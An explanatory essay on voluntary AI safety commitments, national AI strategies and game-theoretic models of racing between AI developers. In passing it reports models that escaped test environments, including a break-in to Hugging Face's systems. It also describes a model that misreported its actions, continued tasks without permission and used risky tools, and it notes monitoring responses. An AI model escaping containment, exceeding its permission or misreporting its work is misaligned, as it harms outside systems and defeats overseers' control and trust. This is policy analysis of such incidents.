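# Voluntary AI safety commitments and national AI strategies: what non-binding governance changes and what it does not

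## What voluntary commitments and national AI strategies are

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a company's public promise about how it will build, test or release AI systems. No law requires the promise or penalises a breach. A national AI strategy is a government document that sets a country's goals for AI, sometimes with budgets and deadlines. The best-known company commitments date from 2023, when the White House got leading developers to sign a common list of promises, and 2024, when the British and South Korean governments did the same. More than 60 governments have published strategies.

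Voluntary commitments and national AI strategies both count as soft law, a loose category of principles, codes and declarations that guide conduct without legal force. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant, in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, define it as any programme that sets serious expectations for conduct but that a government cannot enforce directly. A binding rule, by contrast, is a legal duty that an authority or a court can enforce.

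A voluntary commitment is a company's promise about its own conduct, while a national AI strategy mostly directs a government's own ministries and money. A strategy can announce a research budget, but a legislature or ministry must still allot the money, and any duty on companies needs a separate law.

Governments use soft law partly because it is quick. According to *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), a survey of international agreements by the British research programme K4DD, non-binding instruments have no built-in penalty for non-compliance, which makes it easier to attract participants and to revise the text later. UNESCO's 2021 recommendations on AI ethics apply to all 194 of its member states, a reach that a treaty with penalties would have struggled to achieve.

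### Degrees of bindingness

A commitment can be more or less binding. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) divides this property into obligation, precision and delegation. The paper is about international agreements, but the division carries over well enough to voluntary commitments and national strategies. Obligation means that a rule legally binds someone, precision means that it unambiguously defines the conduct it requires, and delegation means that a third party has authority to interpret and apply it. Each can be high or low independently of the others. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer legally bound the states that joined it, but mostly in general language, or even language that only urged action. The Montreal Protocol set precise rules two years later, but still gave no outside body much authority to apply them. The Helsinki Final Act of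 1975 had no legal force, yet it was more precise than the Vienna Convention.

Their scheme has no separate place for deadlines or penalties, though both matter a good deal for corporate promises. A promise to "invest in safety" is so vague that a company can hardly break it, but if the company promises to publish the results of a named test before each release, anyone can see on release day whether it did. An external auditor can check the parts that the public cannot see, and a penalty gives the company a reason to care what the auditor finds. Gutierrez and Marchant examined 634 AI soft-law programmes published up to 2019 and found that only about 30 percent publicly mentioned any enforcement or implementation mechanism.

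A voluntary commitment with no legal penalty may still help a court decide, after an accident, what reasonable care required. Wildeford notes in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that industry best practice, which often grows out of voluntary commitments, can form the basis of a negligence lawsuit.

### Compliance, additional effect and reduced risk

Suppose a company already runs the same ten hacking tests on every model before release, then signs a pledge to run those ten tests. The company complies fully from the first day without changing what it does. The pledge's additional effect, meaning the change in behaviour that would not have happened without it, is zero. If the pledge leads the company to add an eleventh test, which checks whether a model can help with biological weapons, that test is an additional effect. Whether it makes anyone safer depends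 on factors such as whether the test can detect the danger and whether the company holds back a model that fails.

Treaty scholars have studied the gap between compliance and effectiveness for decades. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) gives the example of whaling treaties, which for most of their history set total catch quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch. Compliance was nearly perfect, but the treaties restrained hardly anyone. Even that record was partly false, because evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had systematically falsified its catch data. The same risk exists wherever companies report on themselves. A commitment can also change behavior without being fully met. A company that promises ten new tests and runs six has broken its word, but it has changed more than a company that promised only what it already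 did.

A high compliance rate is also hard to interpret because the parties choose what to promise. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, compare this to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals can keep its error count low by playing easier pieces, so the count means little until one knows how hard the music was. They measure an agreement's difficulty by its "depth", which is how far it requires the parties to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe that alternative directly, so Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it either from conduct at the time of signing or from the trend up to then. For AI companies, the choice between these baselines could matter a lot, since a developer whose models grow more capable each year would probably have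 added some tests anyway.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

On July 21, 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight commitments. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In short, the companies promised to:

1. subject models to internal and external "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave or show dangerous abilities;
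2. work toward sharing information about risks, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. give users a way to tell whether audio or images come from AI, for instance by watermarking;
6. publish reports on the capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses of significant new models;
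7. prioritise research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy;
8. develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time, to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The commitments vary widely in what they require. The red-teaming commitment lists specific dangers for testers to examine, including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and a model's ability to copy itself. The reporting commitment covers every significant public release within scope, so an outsider can look for the report. The seventh commitment includes a promise of "empowering trust and safety teams", which almost any company could say it does, and the eighth comes close to describing the companies' ordinary business.

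Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples given of that frontier. Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. For that round, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The change made sense because, under the July wording, a company well behind the frontier might never have had a model in scope. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

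The commitments had no deadlines. The companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the administration described them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". On the day of the announcement, the Associated Press reported in *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards* (2023) that the commitments left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. When Wang and colleagues later scored the signatories, they found no criteria in the text for deciding whether a company had done enough, so they had to write 30 yes-or-no indicators of their own.

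KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* reports that White House officials acknowledged some companies had already put some of the 2023 commitments into practice. Most already ran red-teaming exercises internally. According to the article, the new part was that all seven companies agreed to let outside experts test their systems before release. Any additional effect of the commitments is therefore more likely to show up in external testing than in red-teaming in general.

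### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

On May 21, 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced a second and more ambitious text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen organisations signed it. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI and xAI. The other seven were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Four more joined later: Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and MiniMax. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists all four in its register, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

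The signatories reaffirmed nearly everything on the White House list as current best practice. Each also promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. A safety framework is a policy on which risks the signatory regards as severe and what it will do about them.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces eight numbered paragraphs describing what the companies will do. The first four form a procedure. The company assesses a model's risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It then explains how safeguards will keep risks within those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one of them. This last step includes the strongest promise in either text. In the extreme, the signatories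 "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risks below the threshold.

In the remaining paragraphs, companies commit to keep improving their methods, to assign staff and resources to the work, and to report publicly on how they carry it out, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They also commit to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their risks and their adherence to the framework. A company that involves no outsiders appears to satisfy that last paragraph if it says so publicly.

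The promise to stop is similarly loose. Each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judges whether the remaining risk falls below them. The signatories accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but they reserved the right to change their approaches as long as they explain the changes publicly. On a plain reading, a developer whose model approaches a threshold could therefore change the threshold, publish its reasons and remain in compliance.

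For some signatories, part of the promise described existing practice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records that several companies had begun publishing such frameworks in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. The December 2025 version of the study lists twelve companies with published frameworks. It also quotes a binding counterpart, California's Senate Bill 53, which requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. A developer that breaks its own published framework therefore breaks the law. But the passage on thresholds only requires developers to describe how they define and assess them, not to set them at a particular level, so the law leaves much of the framework's content to the company.

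### Other instruments, and the problem of counting them

Several related documents are easy to confuse with these two. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 is a statement by governments. Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* correctly gives its signatories as 28 countries and the European Union, but mistakenly treats it as a pledge by companies. The Seoul Declaration, which the leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted on the same day as the company commitments, is also a statement by governments. The G7's International Code of Conduct and Canada's voluntary code on advanced generative AI address companies, as do China's industry commitments. METR describes the Chinese commitments as mirroring the Seoul text, and Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, treats them as a sign of convergence.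 The Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention on AI differs from these documents because it binds the states that become parties to it.

No reliable count of corporate AI safety pledges seems to exist, so claims that companies have made "hundreds" of AI commitments need some care. Published counts cover something broader, and they disagree. *Soft Law Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), in an IEEE magazine, cites tallies of 36, 80 and more than 150 documents on AI ethics, alongside the 634 soft-law programmes in the Arizona State database. The 634 include documents by governments, charities and standards bodies. *Soft law 2.0*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, classifies 344 of them as recommendations or strategies, 158 as statements of principles, and only 28 as certification schemes, voluntary programmes, moratoria or bans. The database stops at the end of 2019, before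 any of the pledges described here.

One can still reach "hundreds" by counting each signatory's promises separately. Sixteen signatories to eight White House commitments make 128 promises, and twenty signatories to eight Seoul paragraphs make another 160. But these promises come from only two texts, and many of the same companies signed both.

### What a promise costs to keep

The depth of promises matters more than their number, because shallow promises need little enforcement. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. The deeper the cut, the more each side gains by cheating. A threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to hold both to a 5 percent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. Those figures depend on the model's assumptions, and companies are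 not states, but the same reasoning applies to a developer deciding whether to keep its word. Continuing the red-teaming it already does takes almost no extra effort. Holding back a finished model while competitors release theirs could lose it customers and investors, and neither the White House text nor the Seoul text attaches any penalty to releasing the model anyway. The incentive to hold it back must therefore come from the developer's reputation, the risk of a lawsuit, the prospect of legislation, or perhaps public money under a national strategy.

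## The case for relying on voluntary commitments

Defenders of voluntary commitments base their case mostly on timing, and rarely claim that companies always keep their word. They argue that governments do not yet know enough to write good rules for frontier AI, so a promise that a company can make this month and improve next month may do more good than a law that arrives late or gets the details wrong.

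The Trump administration took this route in autumn 2026, when the White House and several leading developers released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the document as a voluntary path toward a self-regulation standard and "in many ways a positive step", but one that leaves other questions unanswered. David Sacks, whom Trump made his AI adviser in 2025, has bluntly attacked the alternative. According to Fortune (2026), he said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a DMV for AI, a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues.

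Amodei's position is mixed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) summarises an essay in which he complained that legislation "moves very slowly" compared with AI but still asked for binding regulation. He is also the best-known advocate of the idea that one company's voluntary conduct can improve the conduct of a whole industry.

### The argument from flexibility

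OpenAI's response to a break-in in the summer of 2026 illustrates the argument fairly well. In July, during an internal test of hacking ability, one of its unreleased models broke out of its closed test environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, an article by 杨 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that researchers took about a week to discover the break-in. By August 18 OpenAI was extending its monitoring to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, often with access to software tools. It aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. A legislature could hardly have passed a law in those few weeks, and it would have struggled to judge whether 30 minutes was the right target.

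Outsiders often do not know what to ask for. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the company already had a tool for detecting what a model was trying to do, but had not used it in that test because it had underestimated the model. A regulator who had never heard of the tool could not have required it. But OpenAI's failure to use it shows that inside knowledge does not guarantee good judgment.

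Pachocki also said that some of the new protections went beyond OpenAI's safety framework, which the company now planned to revise. Defenders of voluntary commitments can cite this as an example of a company learning, but it offers them limited support, because a law sets only a minimum and OpenAI could have exceeded that too. Flexibility matters more when a required measure turns out to be useless or harmful. A company can drop its own rule in a week, even a useful one, while a legal duty stays in place until somebody amends it.

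Voluntary commitments can also cover developers in different countries more easily than statutes can. The Seoul commitments have signatories from six countries, including China and the United Arab Emirates, whereas an American statute has little force over a developer in Beijing that does not sell in America.

Finally, companies can try a practice before a legislature requires it. Safety frameworks began as company policies in 2023, and California later made them compulsory for large frontier developers. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models, according to 刘 (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* on the news site Yicai. A regulator would want this figure, and outsiders could not have estimated it even roughly before OpenAI tried the monitoring.

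### The race to the top

These points show why a company might be good at writing safety rules, but not why it would want to write costly ones when its rivals do not. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei answers this with what he calls the "Race to the Top".

The process starts when one company adopts a safety practice, which Amodei calls X, and becomes known for it. Some job candidates then choose that company because of X. Amodei says Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that he asks those who came for such a reason to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become "much more interested in X". Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals then adopt X to compete, and the first company loses its advantage. If X is a technical method, rivals can copy it directly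 once it is published.

Skilled AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so if enough of them care about safety, a company that neglects it has to pay more for staff or settle for worse ones. But this incentive only applies to what candidates can see. They can see whether a company has published a safety framework, but will find it much harder to tell whether the tests behind it are any good, so a rival might copy the framework without doing the testing.

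Amodei concedes that a responsible company influences its rivals most when it leads the field, but that staying in the lead also makes the field move faster. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one toward better practices and one toward superintelligence. If even the best current practices are badly inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, that is a poor trade. Mowshowitz also points out that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise a given practice there whether or not they care about it, so rivals may overestimate how much it matters to recruits, which in this case probably does some good.

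Amodei's evidence for copying is his own experience as a recruiter. The spread of safety frameworks is a more independent test, and at first sight it seems to support him. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed before the end of the year, and METR's list had grown to twelve companies by December 2025.

But governments asked for the same thing at Seoul in May 2024, so any framework published afterwards could be a response to that request, or to the prospect of a law like California's, rather than to a competitor's success in hiring. Only the handful published before then avoid this problem, and even those have another possible explanation, since companies that build similar models and hire from the same small pool of researchers may reach similar policies without copying each other. Twelve is also a little low for either theory, since twenty organisations had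 signed the Seoul promise.

The same difficulty arises with a newer practice. In autumn 2026 Anthropic committed on its own to "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Amodei notes that a White House accord then recommended similar steps to the whole industry. If rivals adopt the practice, they will be following a government's recommendation as well as Anthropic's example. That would still be a success for voluntary action, but we would learn little from it about job candidates.

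### Self-imposed restraint in 2026

Publishing a document takes a company little effort, so a better test of its commitment is whether it gives up something valuable when no law clearly requires it to. There were several such cases in 2026.

Anthropic delayed general access to its powerful Mythos-class models until June 2026. In October, in a public reply to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, Amodei listed the delay among choices that had been "very costly to us commercially". Reviewing the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that these choices cost the company a good deal, but suspects that other considerations, not visible to the public, forced several of them. Calvin had offered his own list, which included $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research, and a revised safety framework that no longer commits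 Anthropic to slow or stop on its own. Amodei defended the first two as ordinary business and the third as necessary flexibility. Both lists can be accurate, because a company can delay one model and still build as fast as it can overall.

OpenAI's training pause is better documented. The Chinese news agency 财联社 reported in *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”* (2026) that on August 7 OpenAI announced its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the "Critical" hacking level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI said it would pause any Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On August 18 it disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. Some of that work had resumed, but its largest planned run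 was still on hold, and executives did not estimate how long the delays would last.

OpenAI's pause may be the best evidence that a safety framework can change what a company does. The framework calls for safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, and OpenAI halted work that lacked them. Yet the pause came only weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, which ABC News mentions in its headline, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). OpenAI might well have paused after such an embarrassment even without a framework. California law also already required large developers to comply with their published frameworks, so there was some legal pressure to pause.

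The commercial cost of the pause is hard to estimate. 刘 reports that OpenAI's operating loss had already grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in a quarter, and that some investors were unhappy with the company's growth. Both problems would make a pause more damaging. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the time that new models were still coming soon and that the delay would affect later ones. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, less than four weeks after the announcement.

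A second, broader pause reportedly began on September 20. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an AI-written digest of an article in The Verge, describes a halt to all training, testing and tool use on OpenAI's top models after another model escaped its test environment. The digest is weak evidence for such a large claim, but if it is right, this pause also followed an incident.

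In late September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because of doubts about whether the model stayed within authorised limits and reported its actions accurately (Geo News, *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns*, 2026). *消息称 OpenAI 取消发布 AI 模型 GPT‑6.1 Astra* (杨, 2026), a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting on the Chinese site DoNews, adds that the model deceived people more often than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, continued tasks without the user's permission, and tried to use outside tools even when that was risky. The decision came just before OpenAI's developer conference, where it usually presents new products.

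Giving up a launch at that moment must have hurt OpenAI, but customers would also have hated these faults. A business that hands work to an AI agent wants to know whether the agent has finished it, so OpenAI had ordinary commercial reasons to hold the model back. It also had other models to sell, since GPT-6 Astra and two further models, Sol and Luna, had all come out that same month, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. A model that is dangerous in the hands of criminals but works well for everyone else would be a harder test of a company's restraint.

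Anthropic's announcement of November 30, 2026 comes closer to meeting that test. It contained several measures, and CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) conflates two of them. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, with no end date, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. It had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. Separately, it had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company would extend that delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

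Unlike OpenAI's pause in August, the training delay was not prompted by an incident, according to Amodei. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart; it would be half of a three-month gap.

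Other details make the delay look smaller. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei wrote in a footnote that this would recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). A few weeks earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). By a crude calculation, a company that works at double speed but stops completely for six weeks still makes as much progress in a year as it would have made in about 92 weeks at its earlier pace.

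Investors do not seem to have minded the pause. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence, particularly since Nolan also reports that rumours about an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend. But if investors were rewarding the pause, other companies may find it easy to copy, which would help the race to the top. It would also weaken the claim that Anthropic made a sacrifice, and the pause would then be little evidence of what the company would do if restraint were expensive.

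OpenAI announced its training pause more than three months before Anthropic announced one, which also fits poorly with a simple account in which Anthropic leads and others follow. When Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown in September and Altman agreed, OpenAI had already stopped some of its training.

### When a weak law makes things worse

Voluntary commitments look better if the likely alternative is a bad law. A common worry is that large companies will shape regulation to burden their smaller competitors. According to Fortune, Amodei has responded that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies down and favour smaller ones, for instance by exempting firms below a certain revenue.

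*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) identifies a subtler problem, using a model with two players. A "generalist" builds a general-purpose AI model, and a "specialist" then adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. Each can pay to make the product safer, but the cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so each extra bit of safety costs more than the last. The two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. The generalist moves first. A regulator can set a minimum safety level, or floor, for either player or both.

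Suppose the two split the revenue equally and the constants in the model all equal 1. The formulas then give these results:

| Rule | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Floor of 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Floors of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
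| The same levels as a promise, with no law | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |

With no law, the product's final safety is 0.50. A legal floor of 0.49 makes the product slightly less safe, even though the product already exceeds that floor. The generalist knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever happens, so it can spend nothing on safety and leave the specialist to provide all of it. The generalist loses a little revenue but saves its whole safety budget. The specialist still makes a tiny profit, so it stays in business.

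Laufer and colleagues prove that such a floor exists in this version of the model however the players divide the revenue, as long as each gets some. They also prove that the effect disappears if the floor is at or above the safety level the market would reach without it. The danger comes from a floor that is too low and applies only to the specialist.

This makes the paper a poor argument against the laws that frontier developers face. California's law applies to large developers of general-purpose models, who are the generalists in the paper. In a numerical example with three specialists, Laufer and colleagues find that a safety floor for the generalist alone slightly improves safety in all three products. The paper's model also leaves out much of what makes frontier AI worrying. It has only one generalist, so there is no race between generalists, and it assumes that customers pay more for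 a safer product.

The paper's second result supports regulation. With well-chosen floors for both players, final safety doubles in the example above and both of them earn more. A voluntary agreement to do the same would fail. As the last row of the table shows, once the generalist has added its 0.50, the specialist earns more by stopping at 0.75 than by going on to 1 as it promised. The generalist would then be worse off than with no deal, and because it can foresee this, it does not make one. A law lets each side trust the other, which is why Laufer and colleagues call regulation a "commitment device" and suggest that companies might rationally ask for it.

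### Restraint that a company can end

The pauses of 2026 have the same weakness as that last row, because each company decides for itself when to stop pausing. Anthropic will resume general releases when it judges its classifiers good enough, and OpenAI will continue work on its largest models when it judges its security controls strict enough. 刘 describes users asking what evidence anyone outside OpenAI would see, and suspecting that "paused for safety" might become a convenient explanation for a training run that had gone badly. Commenters on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) raised a similar doubt about Anthropic. One wondered whether the delay was just the natural gap between training runs. Another replied that after such a public statement an employee would probably expose a fake pause, which is plausible but depends on an employee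 being willing to take that risk.

Competition limits how long even a sincere pause can last. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic said a worldwide slowdown would probably be good, but warned that if a single company stopped, its rivals would race ahead. Altman seems to agree. He told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). Siddiqui also notes that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

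Comparing Anthropic's current practice with the law Amodei wants gives a rough measure of how much longer a company might wait if its competitors had to wait too. The law would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Until such a law exists, Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own.

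## The case that promises leave incentives unchanged

Anthropic's trial wait is less than a quarter as long as the one Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone. Critics of voluntary commitments attribute gaps like this to incentives. Safety work costs money and delays products, and a rival that skips it can release first. If something goes wrong, most of the damage falls on people outside the company. A promise with no penalty changes none of this, so when keeping it becomes expensive, the company still does better by breaking it.

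The July break-in, in which OpenAI's model got into Hugging Face's systems, is a small example of harm to outsiders. It did little economic damage, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Few companies could pay for that much damage. Their owners can lose at most what the company is worth, so the public would bear the rest.

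### Two companies

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to be careful or race. The table gives their profits in arbitrary units, with A's first.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two companies, A and B, can each race or be careful. If B is careful, A earns 4 by racing and 3 by being careful. If B races, A earns 2 by racing and 1 by being careful. Racing therefore earns A 1 more whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and earn 2 each, although both would have earned 3 by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising each other to be careful doesn't change these payoffs, so the companies still race.

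A penalty makes care the better choice only if it costs a racer more than 1 on average. If only a quarter of breaches are detected, the penalty must exceed 4, which is more than a lone racer's entire profit. A company with no other assets can go bankrupt instead of paying. A regulator can reduce the penalty needed by catching more breaches. If it detects half of them, any penalty above 2 is enough. It can also block a dangerous model in advance, which works however little money the company has.

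Even without a court to enforce a promise, a company that breaks it may lose customers and staff. The promise itself can create these losses, because people tend to resent a broken promise more than the lack of one. The claim that promises leave incentives unchanged is therefore too strong if taken literally. A more defensible claim is that the loss of reputation is usually smaller than the gain from racing. For example, if a company loses 0.3 in goodwill by breaking the promise, it still gains 0.7 by racing.

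The table also covers only the two companies. Racing might cause the public an expected loss of 10 or of 1,000, but the loss would not reduce either company's profits unless the law made that company pay for it.

### When a promise is enough

The result depends on the payoffs. Suppose each company earns 5 instead of 3 when both are careful, perhaps because businesses buy far more AI when no developer has had a serious accident. A company with a careful rival now earns 5 by being careful and only 4 by racing. If the rival races, the company still does better by racing, earning 2 instead of 1. Each company therefore wants to do whatever the other does, and with these numbers it should be careful if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful. A promise could give it that confidence even if there were no penalty for breaking it.

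A company that secretly plans to race also wants its rival to be careful, because racing against a careful rival earns it 4 instead of 2. It would therefore make the same promise as an honest company, so the promise alone is weak evidence of what a company will do. A visible and burdensome step, such as giving outside evaluators access to its staff and systems, is more convincing.

Repetition can help even with the original payoffs. Suppose the companies face the same choice every year, and each is careful until the other races, and then races every year after that. A company that races first gains 1 that year but loses 1 in every later year, when it earns 2 instead of 3. If it gives each year half the weight of the year before, the later losses add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, or 1, which cancels the gain. The threat of permanent retaliation can therefore keep both companies careful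 as long as each gives next year at least half the weight of this year.

Slow detection raises the necessary weight. If the rival takes two rounds to notice, the racer collects its extra 1 twice, and the necessary weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. A company's actual weight also depends on the chance that there will be a next round. A patient company might value next year at 0.9 of this year. If it thinks there is an even chance that someone wins the race for good this year, its weight falls to 0.45, which is below 0.5, so it races.

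Retaliation also harms the public, because the careful company punishes its rival by becoming careless itself, which leaves two reckless developers instead of one.

### Which game AI companies are playing

A coordination game with many players is fragile if one careless company can spoil the result for everyone. Suppose each rival is 90 percent likely to be careful, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are careful is 81 percent with two rivals, but only 48 percent with seven. Twenty organisations signed the Seoul commitments, but far fewer companies than that are near the frontier at any time, which makes the problem smaller.

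A missing safety report is an obvious breach on release day, but breaches inside the company before then are harder to see. OpenAI's own researchers took about a week to discover the July break-in, and a rival would have been even less likely to spot it. Anthropic's 14-day wait is also hard to check, since outsiders never see when the company starts using a new model in its own research.

The value of being first is the hardest part to judge. AI companies release models several times a year and compete for the same customers and staff, so their competition looks like a repeated game. But Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. If a small lead now lets a company pull further ahead, later rounds count for less. The prize is also enormous. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace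 the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion.

Promises about public releases therefore probably have some force of their own, since rivals can see a breach and will have many chances to respond. Promises about internal training and research are closer to the one-off game. These are the promises that matter most if AI is speeding up its own development.

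### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first AI, which they expect to be powerful enough to transform the world. The winner takes the main prize. Luck determines each team's capability, and each team then chooses a safety level from 0, meaning no precautions, to 1, meaning no risk of disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose 0.7, its AI has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

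A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and a team that wins safely gets 1. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing to that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster.

In a race between two teams that know each other's capability, suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the second team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than 0.3. This gives the second team nearly a 30 percent chance of a safe victory, whereas staying behind is worth nothing to it at that level of enmity. To stay in front, the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.2, so that the second team could overtake it only by taking no precautions at all, which would make disaster certain. The leader then wins,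 with an 80 percent chance of disaster.

With two informed teams, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, a leader with a lead of 0.2 can raise its safety level from 0.2 to 0.4. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, it can choose full safety. Small leads, like those Amodei describes among American companies, are dangerous because the leader has little room to slow down.

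The leading team's advantage tends to shrink as more teams compete. If capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best team is on average 1/3 ahead of the second-best when there are two teams, but only 1/6 ahead when there are five. With full enmity and full information, going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from about 67 to 83 percent.

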